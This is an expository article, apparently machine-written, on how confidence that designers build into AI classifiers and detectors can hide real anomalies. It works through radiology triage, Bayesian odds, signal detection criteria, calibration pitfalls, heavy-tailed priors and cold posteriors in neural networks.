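# How confidence built in by designers can suppress warnings about real anomalies

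## What it means to tell a model where to be confident

Many AI systems pick out the few cases that need attention from a much larger number that do not, such as the one fracture in a morning's X-rays or the failing machine in a data centre's logs. The people who build these systems usually expect certain cases to be easy, and they can make a system confident about those cases in several ways. This reduces false alarms and saves staff time, but it may also hide some real problems that look like easy cases.

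Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, gave 300 X-rays to 26 recently qualified radiologists and to Smarturgences, a commercial program from the French company Milvue. One X-ray showed an adult pelvis with denser and larger bone than normal on the right side, a sign of Paget's disease, in which the body rebuilds bone abnormally. Twenty-five of the radiologists recognised the disease, but Smarturgences returned "normal". Milvue had trained it on more than 600,000 radiographs to detect seven types of finding, including fractures, dislocations and lung nodules, but not Paget's disease.

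The program gave no reading for 41 of the 300 films because they showed skulls, spines, abdomens and other body parts it could not interpret. It had no similar way to withhold a reading when a film showed a disease it could not interpret. It also graded its findings as certain or doubtful only when it found something, so a "normal" came with no sign of doubt. This was a mock examination, and Milvue never meant the program to read films alone. But if a hospital had used the same output to decide which films a radiologist could skip, this film would have been among them. *Diagnostic Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Software*, a later evaluation of Milvue's software on emergency bone X-rays, still used a separate table for findings outside the software's training, including joint disease.

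### The terms

*Confidence* means the probability a system assigns to its own answer. An image classifier computes a score for each of its labels, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Designers usually take the largest of these as the confidence. A language model can also state its confidence as a figure in words. Because a classifier divides all the probability among its labels, "none of these" gets no share unless somebody adds it as a label. *Lev-3B* (Betthauser, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that the probability its log-reading model assigns to one attack technique is not the probability that an attack is under way.

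*Calibration* is the agreement between a program's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated program calls a thousand films normal with 99% confidence, about 990 of them are normal. But this agreement holds only on average. If the other ten films are all the cases of Paget's disease in the pile, the program is perfectly calibrated even though it has missed the disease every time.

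An *anomaly* is a case that departs from the normal pattern in a way that matters to the user. *CAVE* (2025), a study of odd scenes in photographs, also distinguishes anomalies from cases that are merely rare. A doctor looking for injuries needs to know about a broken wrist, which is common, but may not need to know about an extra rib, which is rare. An *out-of-distribution* input is of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as a photograph of an airplane given to a program trained only on cats and dogs. A healthy chest filmed on a new make of scanner may be out-of-distribution without being an anomaly. An anomaly can also be of a kind that the training data did contain. Some of Milvue's 600,000 training films may well have shown Paget's disease, with no label for it, in which case the disease was an anomaly but not out-of-distribution.

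*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and equals −Σ p log p, summed over the options. Using base-2 logarithms, a prediction of 50% "normal" and 50% "abnormal" has an entropy of 1 bit, and a prediction of 99% and 1% has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. With two labels, lower entropy always means higher confidence.

Uncertainty comes in two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data and would remain even with more data, as when a film is so blurred that experienced radiologists disagree about it. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge in the model, which Manchingal's *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) traces to limited, biased or incomplete training data. A program trained on three cases of Paget's disease would gain from training on three hundred. Designers often want a model to be confident because they believe there is little noise, for example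 that the labels are clean. But an unfamiliar kind of anomaly involves missing knowledge, and a single confidence figure mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

Even a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty may not be enough to detect an anomaly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that epistemic uncertainty concerns which of the known labels is right. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, a model's epistemic uncertainty shrinks to nothing, but the model can still be shown an airplane, which neither label fits.

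### Five ways to build confidence in

Designers can put an expectation into a system at five points, from before it is trained to after it has answered. Any such expectation is loosely a *designer prior*, though only one of the five is a prior in the strict sense of probability theory.

In a Bayesian neural network, training weighs many possible settings of the network against one another, starting from a prior that makes some settings more plausible than others. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) introduces DirClip, a prior that favours settings with confident predictions. It starts from the Dirichlet distribution, whose log density for predicted probabilities p is, up to a constant, (α − 1) Σ log p. With α below 1, this grows as the probability of any label approaches zero, so the prior favours networks that put most of their probability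 on one label. Because the log density grows without limit, DirClip clips it.

Designers have a good reason to want such a prior. Standard image collections contain few wrong labels, and Bayesian networks often overestimate the noise in those labels and fit them poorly. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, describe the belief that asking people to label the same images again would teach us little. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) recommends that practitioners express such beliefs explicitly, for instance by sharpening the weight that the model gives to each label. However, the belief is about the training images and may not be true of anything else. A confident prior also does not always produce a confident model. When Marek and colleagues varied the spread of an ordinary prior, confidence changed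 a great deal before training but hardly at all after it.

A designer who wants fewer hedged answers can instead change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, by adding a term that rewards low entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tried this on a language model they were training to solve mathematics problems. Ordinary training had already raised the probability the model gave to both its right and wrong solutions and narrowed the gap between them. A small reward for low entropy made this overconfidence worse, and a small reward for high entropy reduced it.

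Filtering the training data is the least visible way to tell a model where to be confident. Dropping ambiguous or difficult examples makes the data cleaner and cheaper, since hard examples with reliable answers are expensive. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) puts the cost of GPQA, a set of a few hundred expert-level science questions, at about $120,000. The paper studies probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal state to estimate whether its answer is right. A probe trained only on questions that are easy for the model has almost no examples of the model being uncertain, so its estimates on hard questions carry little information.

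After training, a designer can still move the threshold at which the system raises an alarm, or rescale its probabilities. The usual aim is to reduce false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones. If 100 of a million log sessions are anomalous and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones, operators get about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 real ones. Rescaling normally means dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before softmax turns them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes every answer more confident, and one above 1 makes every answer less confident.

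The last way changes what people do with the model's output, not the model itself. *RADE* (2019) describes an anomaly detector in which a small model settles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to specialised models, because most anomalies turn up among the rest. The specialised models therefore never check an anomaly that the small model settles with confidence. Hospitals have tried similar rules. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) covers software that automatically reports some chest X-rays as normal, while Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, consider moving such X-rays down the queue. The motive appears in the title of another study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*.

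### When a warning disappears

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. In selective prediction, which *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) describes, a program answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. That person spends a few minutes on a wrong answer below the threshold, but one that reaches it goes through unreviewed. A *confident miss* is a real anomaly that goes through as "normal" because the program's confidence reached the threshold. Betthauser and colleagues tested their model on a logging system they had kept out of training and counted 2,105 confident misses and 84 confident false alarms, although the model's probabilities were close to calibrated on the systems it had trained on.

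Built-in confidence can hide an error that would otherwise have been flagged, even when it changes none of the model's answers. Suppose a film shows a real anomaly, but the model's score for "normal" is one unit higher than its score for "abnormal". Softmax converts these scores into a 73% probability of "normal". Halving the temperature doubles the gap between the scores and raises that probability to 88%. If a person reviews every film on which the model is less than 80% confident, they would see this film before the change but not after it, even though the model's accuracy stays the same.

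With two labels, this damage is reversible. Rescaling preserves the order of the cases, so a designer who noticed the problem could restore the old warnings by raising the threshold to about 94%. Changing the threshold no longer works once training has pushed right and wrong answers towards the same confidence, as it began to do in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, because no threshold can separate cases that have the same score.

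The claim under test is therefore fairly narrow. A system loses a warning when two conditions hold together:

1. The anomaly shares the features that mark an input as easy.
2. The system computes its alarm from the same output that the designers, or the training, pushed towards confidence.

If an anomaly lacks the familiar features, confidence tends to fall and the alarm can still work. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that confidence-based detectors succeed mainly for this reason. They trained a network on six kinds of object and then showed it four more. On average, images of the known kinds strongly activated about ten of the network's learned features, and images of the new kinds about six. On their account, confidence drops because familiar features are missing, and anything new in the image contributes little. If so, a new object with enough familiar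 features will cause no drop, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

A classifier may confuse objects that look nothing alike to a person. Li and colleagues observe that a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane has the features the classifier uses to separate the two animals.

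The second condition suggests computing the alarm from something other than the model's confidence, but it is less obvious how separate that source has to be. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether it could pick out dogs as unfamiliar. They measured how far each image's features lay from those of the training images, without using the network's confidence. This gave an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, and no score computed from its features could make up for that. An alarm that doesn't use the confidence output can therefore still fail when that output does, if both depend on the same features.

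### Chosen and absorbed expectations

Designers choose some expectations, and a model learns others from its data without anyone intending it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined the confidence that three language models stated before any training aimed at calibration. Although nobody had added a rule requiring it, the models mostly stated a few high values, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

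The line between the two is blurred, because a choice about one thing can bring in an expectation about another. Developers who train a language model by rewarding right answers have chosen accuracy, but they get overconfidence as a by-product. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that such a reward does not penalise guessing, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that without a term to keep entropy up, training tends to put all the probability on a single solution. Something similar probably happened at Milvue. The company chose seven findings, and everything else, including Paget's disease, came out the same way as a healthy bone, so nobody needed to decide that Paget's counts as normal.

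The log model seems to have picked up its expectation more fully from training. Betthauser and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of normal and anomalous sessions from each of three logging systems, so its confident misses on a fourth system are unlikely to reflect an instruction that anomalies are rare. Designers can switch off an expectation they chose and compare the results, but someone must first discover an expectation that the model learned in training.

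The evidence on this question varies in strength. Probability theory can be used to calculate when an expectation should outweigh a warning sign, but only if someone supplies the numbers. Mathematical analysis of neural networks can trace a mechanism without showing how often it matters. Experiments on classifiers and language models come closest to testing the claim, because researchers can change one factor and count the missed anomalies. Researchers can also change what a radiologist expects to see, but applying those results to a program that classifies films requires further argument.

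Hospital trials give rates from real patients, but they cannot count a miss on a film that nobody rereads. Accident investigations show what can happen when a warning is lost, but investigators mostly study the days that went wrong and have no count of the days when the same rule correctly dismissed a faulty reading.

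## Probability theory: when an expectation outweighs a warning sign

A system that expects almost every case to be normal will sometimes be right to ignore a warning sign. Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate when, and the calculation is simplest in odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so a probability of 1 in 20 is the same as odds of 1 to 19. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

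odds of an anomaly after seeing the sign = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a warning sign appears in anomalies than in normal cases. Suppose a certain shadow appears on half of abnormal X-rays and 1% of normal ones, a ratio of 50. If 1 X-ray in 20 is abnormal, the shadow raises the odds of an abnormality from 1:19 to 50:19, a probability of about 72%. The probability is only 4.8% if 1 X-ray in 1,000 is abnormal, and 0.05% if 1 in 100,000 is.

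If 1 film in 1,000 is abnormal, 10,000 films contain 10 abnormal ones. Five of those show the shadow, but so do about 100 of the normal films, so a film with the shadow is still probably normal. A second sign that also had a likelihood ratio of 50 and was independent of the shadow would raise the probability that the film is abnormal from 4.8% to 71%.

No amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero, because zero times anything is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving any factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Even a very small probability satisfies the rule. Five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 50, raise a probability of one in a million to 99.7%.

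Leaving out a label has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, which few designers would do on purpose. Smarturgences had no output for Paget's disease, so nothing on the pelvis X-ray could have raised the probability it gave that diagnosis.

### What a miss costs

A 4.8% chance of an anomaly does not settle whether to raise an alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose whichever answer has the lowest expected cost. Let q be the probability of an anomaly. Staying silent costs q × (cost of a miss) on average, and raising the alarm costs (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm). The alarm is cheaper when

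q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the system should stay silent at 4.8%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, far below 4.8%. Silence would then do as much harm on average as 48 false alarms, and the alarm would do slightly less harm than one. The rarity of anomalies therefore doesn't justify silence by itself, but it can when combined with the other numbers. With the same relative harms and the same shadow, the alarm stops being worthwhile once anomalies are rarer than about 1 in 50,000.

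Most real systems have a third option, which is to ask a person. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives thresholds for this case, assuming calibrated probabilities and a reviewer who makes no mistakes. In its heart failure example, the decision rule clears a patient automatically only if the probability of disease is below 5%, and acts on the disease automatically only if the probability is at least 80%. These thresholds imply that a miss is 20 times as bad as a review and a false alarm is five times as bad. Without the option of review, the clearing threshold would be 20%, so a patient with a 10% probability of disease would go home instead of seeing a doctor.

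All of this depends on accurate probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when a classifier is overconfident. If designers have pushed a model to output a probability of 0.05% when the true probability is 4.8%, even a correctly set cost-based threshold of 0.1% gives the wrong answer.

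*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured the loss from miscalibrated confidence on Portuguese requests from a collection called MASSIVE. It counted a wrong automatic action as ten times as bad as a human review, so a model should have acted alone only when it was at least 90% confident. With this threshold, a calibrated model's loss was equivalent to 0.248 reviews per item, close to the 0.234 for a threshold fitted to data. A badly calibrated model's loss was 0.99, about the same as reviewing everything. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the comparison became fragile. In one test on 1,000 English items, two versions of a model differed only because one accepted five errors and the other accepted one. At 1,000 to 1, a designer would need to know whether a reported 0.05% chance of error is really 0.05% or 0.2%, and a test set of ordinary size contains too few errors to distinguish them.

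If the probabilities are calibrated, the designer can at least correct for a change of setting. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the designer can then calculate a new threshold whenever the costs of errors or the share of anomalies change. A model trained on equal numbers of normal and abnormal films should report 98% for a film with the shadow. In a clinic where 1 film in 1,000 is abnormal, the probability should be 4.8% on the same evidence. The designer can make this correction after training or, as Elkan proved, change the proportion of normal examples in the training set to suit the costs.

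### How misses rise as anomalies become rarer

Warning signs usually vary in strength, and signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, accounts for this. Suppose the system gives each case a score x. Scores for normal cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for anomalies follow the same curve shifted up by a distance d′. The larger d′ is, the better the score separates the two groups. The system raises an alarm when x exceeds a criterion c.

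To find the best criterion, write p for the prevalence, the share of cases that are anomalies. The likelihood ratio at a score x is the height of the anomaly curve divided by the height of the normal curve, which works out as exp(d′x − d′²/2). If both errors cost the same, the alarm is worthwhile when this ratio exceeds the odds against an anomaly, (1 − p)/p. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives

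c = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves, and the second moves the criterion upwards as anomalies become rarer. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, derive the same result with scores measured from the midpoint. With d′ = 2, it gives these error rates:

| Prevalence | Best criterion | Anomalies missed | Normal cases flagged |
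|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 4.45 | 99.3% | 0.0004% |

The score separates the groups equally well in every row. Only the criterion changes, and each row uses the one that minimises total errors. In 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence, the best criterion misses 90 of the 100 anomalies and flags about five normal cases by mistake. Keeping the criterion at 1.00 would miss only 16 anomalies but would flag nearly 1,600 normal cases. A system that never raised an alarm would make 100 errors, only about five more than the best criterion. A designer who optimises plain accuracy on rare anomalies will therefore end up with a detector that almost never raises an alarm.

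The best criterion also depends on how bad each type of error is. Maniscalco and colleagues account for this by adding the logarithm of the ratio of the two errors' severity, divided by d′, which can cancel the effect of rarity. At 1% prevalence, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the criterion returns to 1.00 and misses fall to 16%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the best criterion misses fewer than 2% of anomalies but flags 56% of normal cases, which few hospitals would tolerate.

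A better score also helps, because the formula divides the effect of rarity by d′. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, doubling d′ to 4 reduces the share of anomalies missed at 1% prevalence from 90% to 20%. A built-in expectation therefore does the most damage where the evidence is weak, which is also where a designer has the most reason to rely on it.

People appear to behave roughly as the model predicts. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that rarity mainly changes searchers' criterion, not their ability to tell targets from other things. However, Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024) note in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* that the criterion often moves less than it should.

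### Perfect calibration with every anomaly missed

Designers often check built-in confidence by measuring calibration, but as the earlier example of Paget's disease showed, a program can pass this check and miss every anomaly. If 10 of 10,000 cases are anomalies, a program that calls every case normal with 99.9% confidence is right 99.9% of the time, so it is well calibrated even though it misses all 10.

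Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, points out that a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the base rate is calibrated, as is one that reports the exact probability for each case, but only the second is informative. In the X-ray example, a program that reported 4.8% for films with the shadow and 0.05% for the rest would be just as well calibrated as one that reported 0.1% for every film.

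The two programs lead to different decisions. Suppose again that one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. With the constant program, a hospital can only flag every film, which produces 9,990 false alarms, or flag none, which misses all ten anomalies and is as bad as 10,000 false alarms. With the program that uses the shadow, it can flag about 105 films and find five of the ten anomalies. The false alarms and misses that remain are together as bad as about 5,100 false alarms. The constant program gives every film the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, and a designer who looked at AUROC as well as calibration would notice the failure.

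The useless program can even get a better calibration score. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider people whose true probabilities of some outcome lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. Under a common measure, expected calibration error, a program that gives everyone a 50% forecast has an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A program that gives each person's true probability has an error of at least one third, because nearly every true probability is a different number and the measure therefore compares each forecast with a single outcome, which is either 0 or 1. The usual remedy is to sort forecasts into bins, but Hartline and colleagues prove that constant forecasts still score at least as well as the true probabilities on all the earlier measures they examine.

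The proposed measure repeatedly splits the forecasts into two groups at a random point. It gives the truthful program the lowest expected error, which removes the incentive to hide information. But because it still measures calibration, its error goes to zero with enough data for any calibrated program, including the one that always gives the same forecast. The measure therefore does not detect that information is missing.

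### The defence, and anomalies that nobody has counted

Designers have a good argument for building in a low expectation of anomalies. Simeone shows that for someone who knows the true probabilities and wants the lowest average loss, the probability given by Bayes' rule contains everything the decision needs. No other way of turning observations into actions does better on average. A designer who left out a correct base rate would do worse on average, as with the detector that flagged nearly 1,600 normal cases to find 74 more anomalies. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare, yet they still call this caution "probably adaptive" in most circumstances. They question it for tasks such as medical screening, where a miss matters more.

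The argument is correct about average loss, but a rule with the lowest average loss may still miss every case of one particular disease. Asking for more caution does not necessarily help. Simeone also describes a risk-averse agent, who picks the action with the best outcome that can be guaranteed with, for example, 95% probability. Given a film with a 4.8% chance of an anomaly, this agent stays silent however large the loss from a miss, because silence causes no loss in 95.2% of such cases. It would raise the alarm if the guarantee had to hold with 99% probability. A designer who uses 95% guarantees as a safety measure could therefore suppress warnings that a rule based on average loss would keep.

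A more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes the base rate is known. For familiar diseases it often is, at least roughly, but a kind of anomaly that has never occurred before has no past cases to count. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an occurrence in the next case as 1/(n + 2) after n cases without one. After 10,000 clean cases that is about 1 in 10,000, but the figure depends on Laplace's starting assumption that every possible rate is equally likely.

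On their own, 10,000 clean cases are compatible with a wide range of anomaly rates. An anomaly that occurs once in 3,300 cases has about a 5% chance of not appearing among them, and one that occurs once in a million will almost certainly not appear. With the shadow and costs used above, the alarm is worthwhile only if anomalies are more common than 1 in 50,000, and a designer cannot determine from 10,000 clean cases whether a new anomaly is that common. To exclude rates above 1 in 50,000 with the same 5% risk of error, the designer would need about 150,000 clean cases and would have to assume that future cases will resemble past ones. The likelihood ratio is also a guess, since nobody can know how often an unseen anomaly would produce the shadow.

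One response is to use a range of base rates instead of a single one. Simeone describes decisions that consider a set of plausible probabilities and choose the action that does best under the least favourable of them. Suppose the rate is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 3,300. If the system stays silent about a film with the shadow, the worst case is a 1.5% chance of missing an anomaly, which is as bad as 15 false alarms. If it raises the alarm, the worst case is one false alarm, so it should raise the alarm. For a film without the shadow, the worst case for staying silent is only as bad as 0.15 of a false alarm, so the system should let the film pass.

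This result seems sensible, but it depends on the range, which somebody has to choose. If the upper limit were 1 in 400, the same rule would flag every film.

### Why some expectations give way to data

Whether strong evidence can overturn an expectation also depends on the shape of the prior, particularly how much probability its tails leave for values far from the expected one. Suppose a designer expects a pump's vibration to be 0 on some scale, give or take 1, and a sensor with an error of the same size reads 10. If both uncertainties follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule puts the vibration at 5, give or take 0.7. That is halfway between the expectation and the reading, though neither supports it. The stated uncertainty doesn't reflect the conflict, because it would also be 0.7 if the sensor had read 1.

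*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) attributes this kind of compromise to the normal distribution's thin tails. Under a normal distribution, the penalty on a value is in effect the square of its distance from the centre. Accepting the reading of 10 would put the estimate 10 units from the expectation, and rejecting it would put the estimate 10 units from the reading, so either choice has a penalty of 100. An estimate halfway between the two is 5 units from each, which gives a total penalty of 50.

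A Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but its tails are much heavier and its penalty rises only with the logarithm of the distance. If the designer's prior has this shape, with a scale of 1, the total penalty is about 9 for accepting the reading and about 32 for choosing a value halfway between the expectation and the reading. The most probable vibration is then 9.8, so the expectation has almost no influence here, though it still has considerable influence when readings are near 0.

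*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) applies the idea to a well-known set of baseball records from 1970. The task is to use the first 45 attempts of each of 18 batters to predict how often he would get a hit over the rest of the season. The standard method uses a normal prior and moves every batter's figure towards the group average of 0.265 by the same proportion. This works well overall, since most strong starts do not last. Frank Howard, for example, started at 0.356 and then hit 0.276. But Roberto Clemente, one of the best batters of the period, started at 0.400 and then hit 0.346, well above the method's prediction of 0.290.

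The standard method's prediction was only slightly further off than the raw figure of 0.400. Its flaw is that it treats an exceptional player exactly as it treats an average one. A wider prior does not fix this, because it weakens the adjustment for everyone. With heavier tails, the model can adjust ordinary players about as much as before and exceptional ones less. Pericchi and Perez report that their robust models' 80% prediction intervals included Clemente's final average, while those of the standard model did not.

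Heavy-tailed priors have limits, however. Gagnon distinguishes a prior centred in the wrong place from one that is much too narrow. A Student distribution, a common heavy-tailed choice, only partly resolves the conflict when the centre is wrong, and it fails when the prior is extremely narrow because it then shrinks to almost a single point. A distribution with still heavier tails resolves the first conflict completely but also fails on the second. To handle both, Gagnon had to construct a prior whose tails never fall. Confidence that designers have built in too strongly is more like the narrow prior, which suggests that a standard heavy-tailed prior may not be enough.

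Gagnon also assumes that the data can be trusted, which an anomaly detector cannot always do. If the designer gives the heavy tails to the sensor's errors and keeps the normal prior, the result of the pump calculation reverses. The most probable vibration is then 0.2, and the model attributes the reading of 10 to a sensor fault. Designers often have good reason to do this, since sensors fail, but they are deciding in advance whether a surprising reading counts as evidence about the pump or about the sensor.

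A practical compromise comes from clinical trials, where statisticians use results from earlier trials as a prior for a new one. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) recommends mixing that prior with a much vaguer one, whose weight is the probability that the earlier results do not apply. Suppose the designer of the pump monitor gives 1% weight to a vague prior with a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 2 would lower that weight to 0.4%, while a reading of 5 would raise it to 39% and a reading of 6 to 91%. A monitor could use this weight as an alarm in its own right, because it is the probability that the designer's expectation does not apply.

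The designer still has to choose the 1%, and nobody knows the right figure for a new kind of fault. But the choice matters little for extreme readings. If the weight is cut from 1% to 0.01%, the vague prior takes over at a reading of about 6.8 instead of about 5.2. Only a weight of zero would prevent it from ever taking over. For moderate evidence, such as the single shadow on the X-ray, the choice of prior still determines the conclusion.

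Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, also writing about clinical trials, suggest that the usual light-tailed priors may be called "dogmatic", because people may know a good deal about where a value is likely to be and how much it varies, but very little about the tails, which matter most when the prior and the data conflict. A designer who picks a normal distribution for convenience is making a strong claim about extreme cases, probably without meaning to. It is uncertain how far the mathematics applies to large systems. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, reviewed fifty years of proofs on such conflicts and concluded that the proofs fell far short of covering models as complex as those in routine practical use.

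## Mathematical analysis: how confidence is set inside neural networks

The expectation in the pump monitor above was easy to read. It was a vibration of 0, give or take 1. In a neural network, the designer sets expectations for thousands or millions of weights, or builds them into the loss. These expectations affect the answers only through training, so their effect is harder to see. For a few methods, though, researchers have worked out how much confidence comes from the data and how much from the designer's settings.

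### Counting each label more than once

In a Bayesian neural network, training multiplies the prior over the network's weights by the likelihood, which is the probability that a network with given weights assigns to the training labels. The result is called the posterior. To make a prediction, the designer draws several sets of weights from the posterior and averages the resulting predictions.

A *cold posterior* is the posterior raised to the power 1/T, where the temperature T is below 1. This raises the likelihood to the same power. The likelihood has one factor for each label, so every label is counted 1/T times.

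Suppose a monitor starts by treating every anomaly rate as equally likely, then sees five cases of some kind, all labeled "normal". By Laplace's rule, the probability that the next case is an anomaly is 1/7, or 14%. At T = 0.1 each label counts ten times, so the five cases count as 50 and the probability falls to 1/52, or 1.9%. Under the heart failure rule described earlier, which cleared patients automatically below 5%, the case would go to a doctor at 14% but not at 1.9%.

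The defence of this practice is that ordinary Bayesian neural networks treat clean labels as if they were noisy. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* gives an example with 100 possible labels and a prior that treats all predictions as equally likely. One label then raises the network's confidence in the right answer to only 2/101, or about 2%, even on the training image. Lowering the temperature T to 0.01 raises that confidence to 50.5%.

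Adlam and colleagues argue that the higher figure is closer to what people actually believe, because someone told that a handwritten digit is a 7 will be nearly certain of it without seeing the digit. The group also tested the idea on artificial data with a known amount of noise. The best predictions came from a temperature below 1 when the model assumed ten times too much noise, above 1 when it assumed ten times too little, and exactly 1 when it assumed the right amount. On this account, cooling corrects a mistaken noise setting and does not add extra confidence.

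Part of the mistake may come from data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as flipped or cropped ones. If an image has K copies and the sampler picks one at random at each step, each copy's label has only 1/K of its full weight. With ten unrelated copies, the five normal labels in the example would together count as half a label, and the probability of an anomaly would be 40%. A temperature of 1/K restores the full weight. But if the copies are nearly identical, this temperature counts the same evidence several times.

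Researchers disagree about how much this explains. Marek and colleagues recount that one group repeated the original cold posterior experiments without augmentation and found no benefit from cooling, while another handled augmented images in a more principled way and still found a benefit. Laurence Aitchison's explanation is that the people who assemble image collections often discard images on which labellers disagree. If so, some of the extra confidence reflects how people selected the images and would not apply in a hospital, which cannot discard its ambiguous films.

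### Priors that reward confidence

Some statisticians object to cold posteriors because they break the rules of probability. If a network gives two labels 50% each, then at T = 0.5 the likelihood squares each figure to 25%, and the two add up to only 50%. One repair is to assign the missing half to an extra label, in effect "none of these", that never occurs in the training data, so fitting the data pushes its share towards zero. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* considers the extra label a reasonable interpretation.

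Marek and colleagues looked for a proper prior with the same effect. They tested DirClip, the clipped Dirichlet prior described earlier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Strengthening the prior raised accuracy on the training images from 88% to 99% and on new test images from 89% to almost 94%, nearly as high as with a cold posterior.

The prior rewards a network for being close to any label, even a wrong one. When the researchers set α below 0.8 and started from random weights, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing, because training could strengthen whichever label the network already favored. They avoided this by starting from a network that already classified every training image correctly.

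Even then, individual networks drawn from the DirClip posterior made extremely confident errors. On almost 10% of the test images, they gave the right label a probability below about 1 in 22,000. Networks from the cold posterior never did this. Marek and colleagues attribute much of the problem to averaging only eight networks, since a single network that gives the right label a reasonable probability can keep the average from falling so low. But DirClip needed about 200 networks to match the likelihood that the cold posterior reached with about 20, which makes it more expensive to use.

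DirClip also rewards confidence only indirectly, by favouring tiny probabilities. With three labels, it can give a higher density to an even split between two of them than to a 99% prediction for one. Marek and colleagues therefore defined a second prior, the confidence prior, whose density is proportional to the largest predicted probability raised to the power 1/T − 1. If the network's top answer is right, multiplying this prior by the ordinary likelihood gives exactly the cold likelihood.

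The two differ when the top answer is wrong. Take an image with two possible labels and T = 0.1. The table shows how much weight each method gives to three possible predictions:

| Probability given to the right label | Confidence prior × likelihood | Cold likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.039 | 0.0000000001 |

A prediction that is 90% confident in the wrong label gets about 40 times the weight of an even split under the confidence prior, but ten million times less weight than an even split under the cold likelihood. The confidence prior also has a local peak where the right label has probability T, so training that moves in small steps can get stuck at 90% confidence in the wrong answer. Marek and colleagues could not sample from this posterior because of such peaks, so there is no accuracy figure for it. Two methods that express the same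 belief about clean labels can therefore treat a misclassified anomaly in opposite ways, even when the anomaly is in the training set with its correct label.

### From training labels to unfamiliar inputs

All these methods assume that labelling the same image again would teach us little. That assumption supports a figure like 1/52 if all five labels belong to one film and the question is whether a sixth reader would call it abnormal. If the labels belong to five different films and the question is whether the next film is abnormal, the figure should stay at 1/7, because five clean labels are still evidence from only five films. A network that cannot distinguish the films gives the same answer to both questions.

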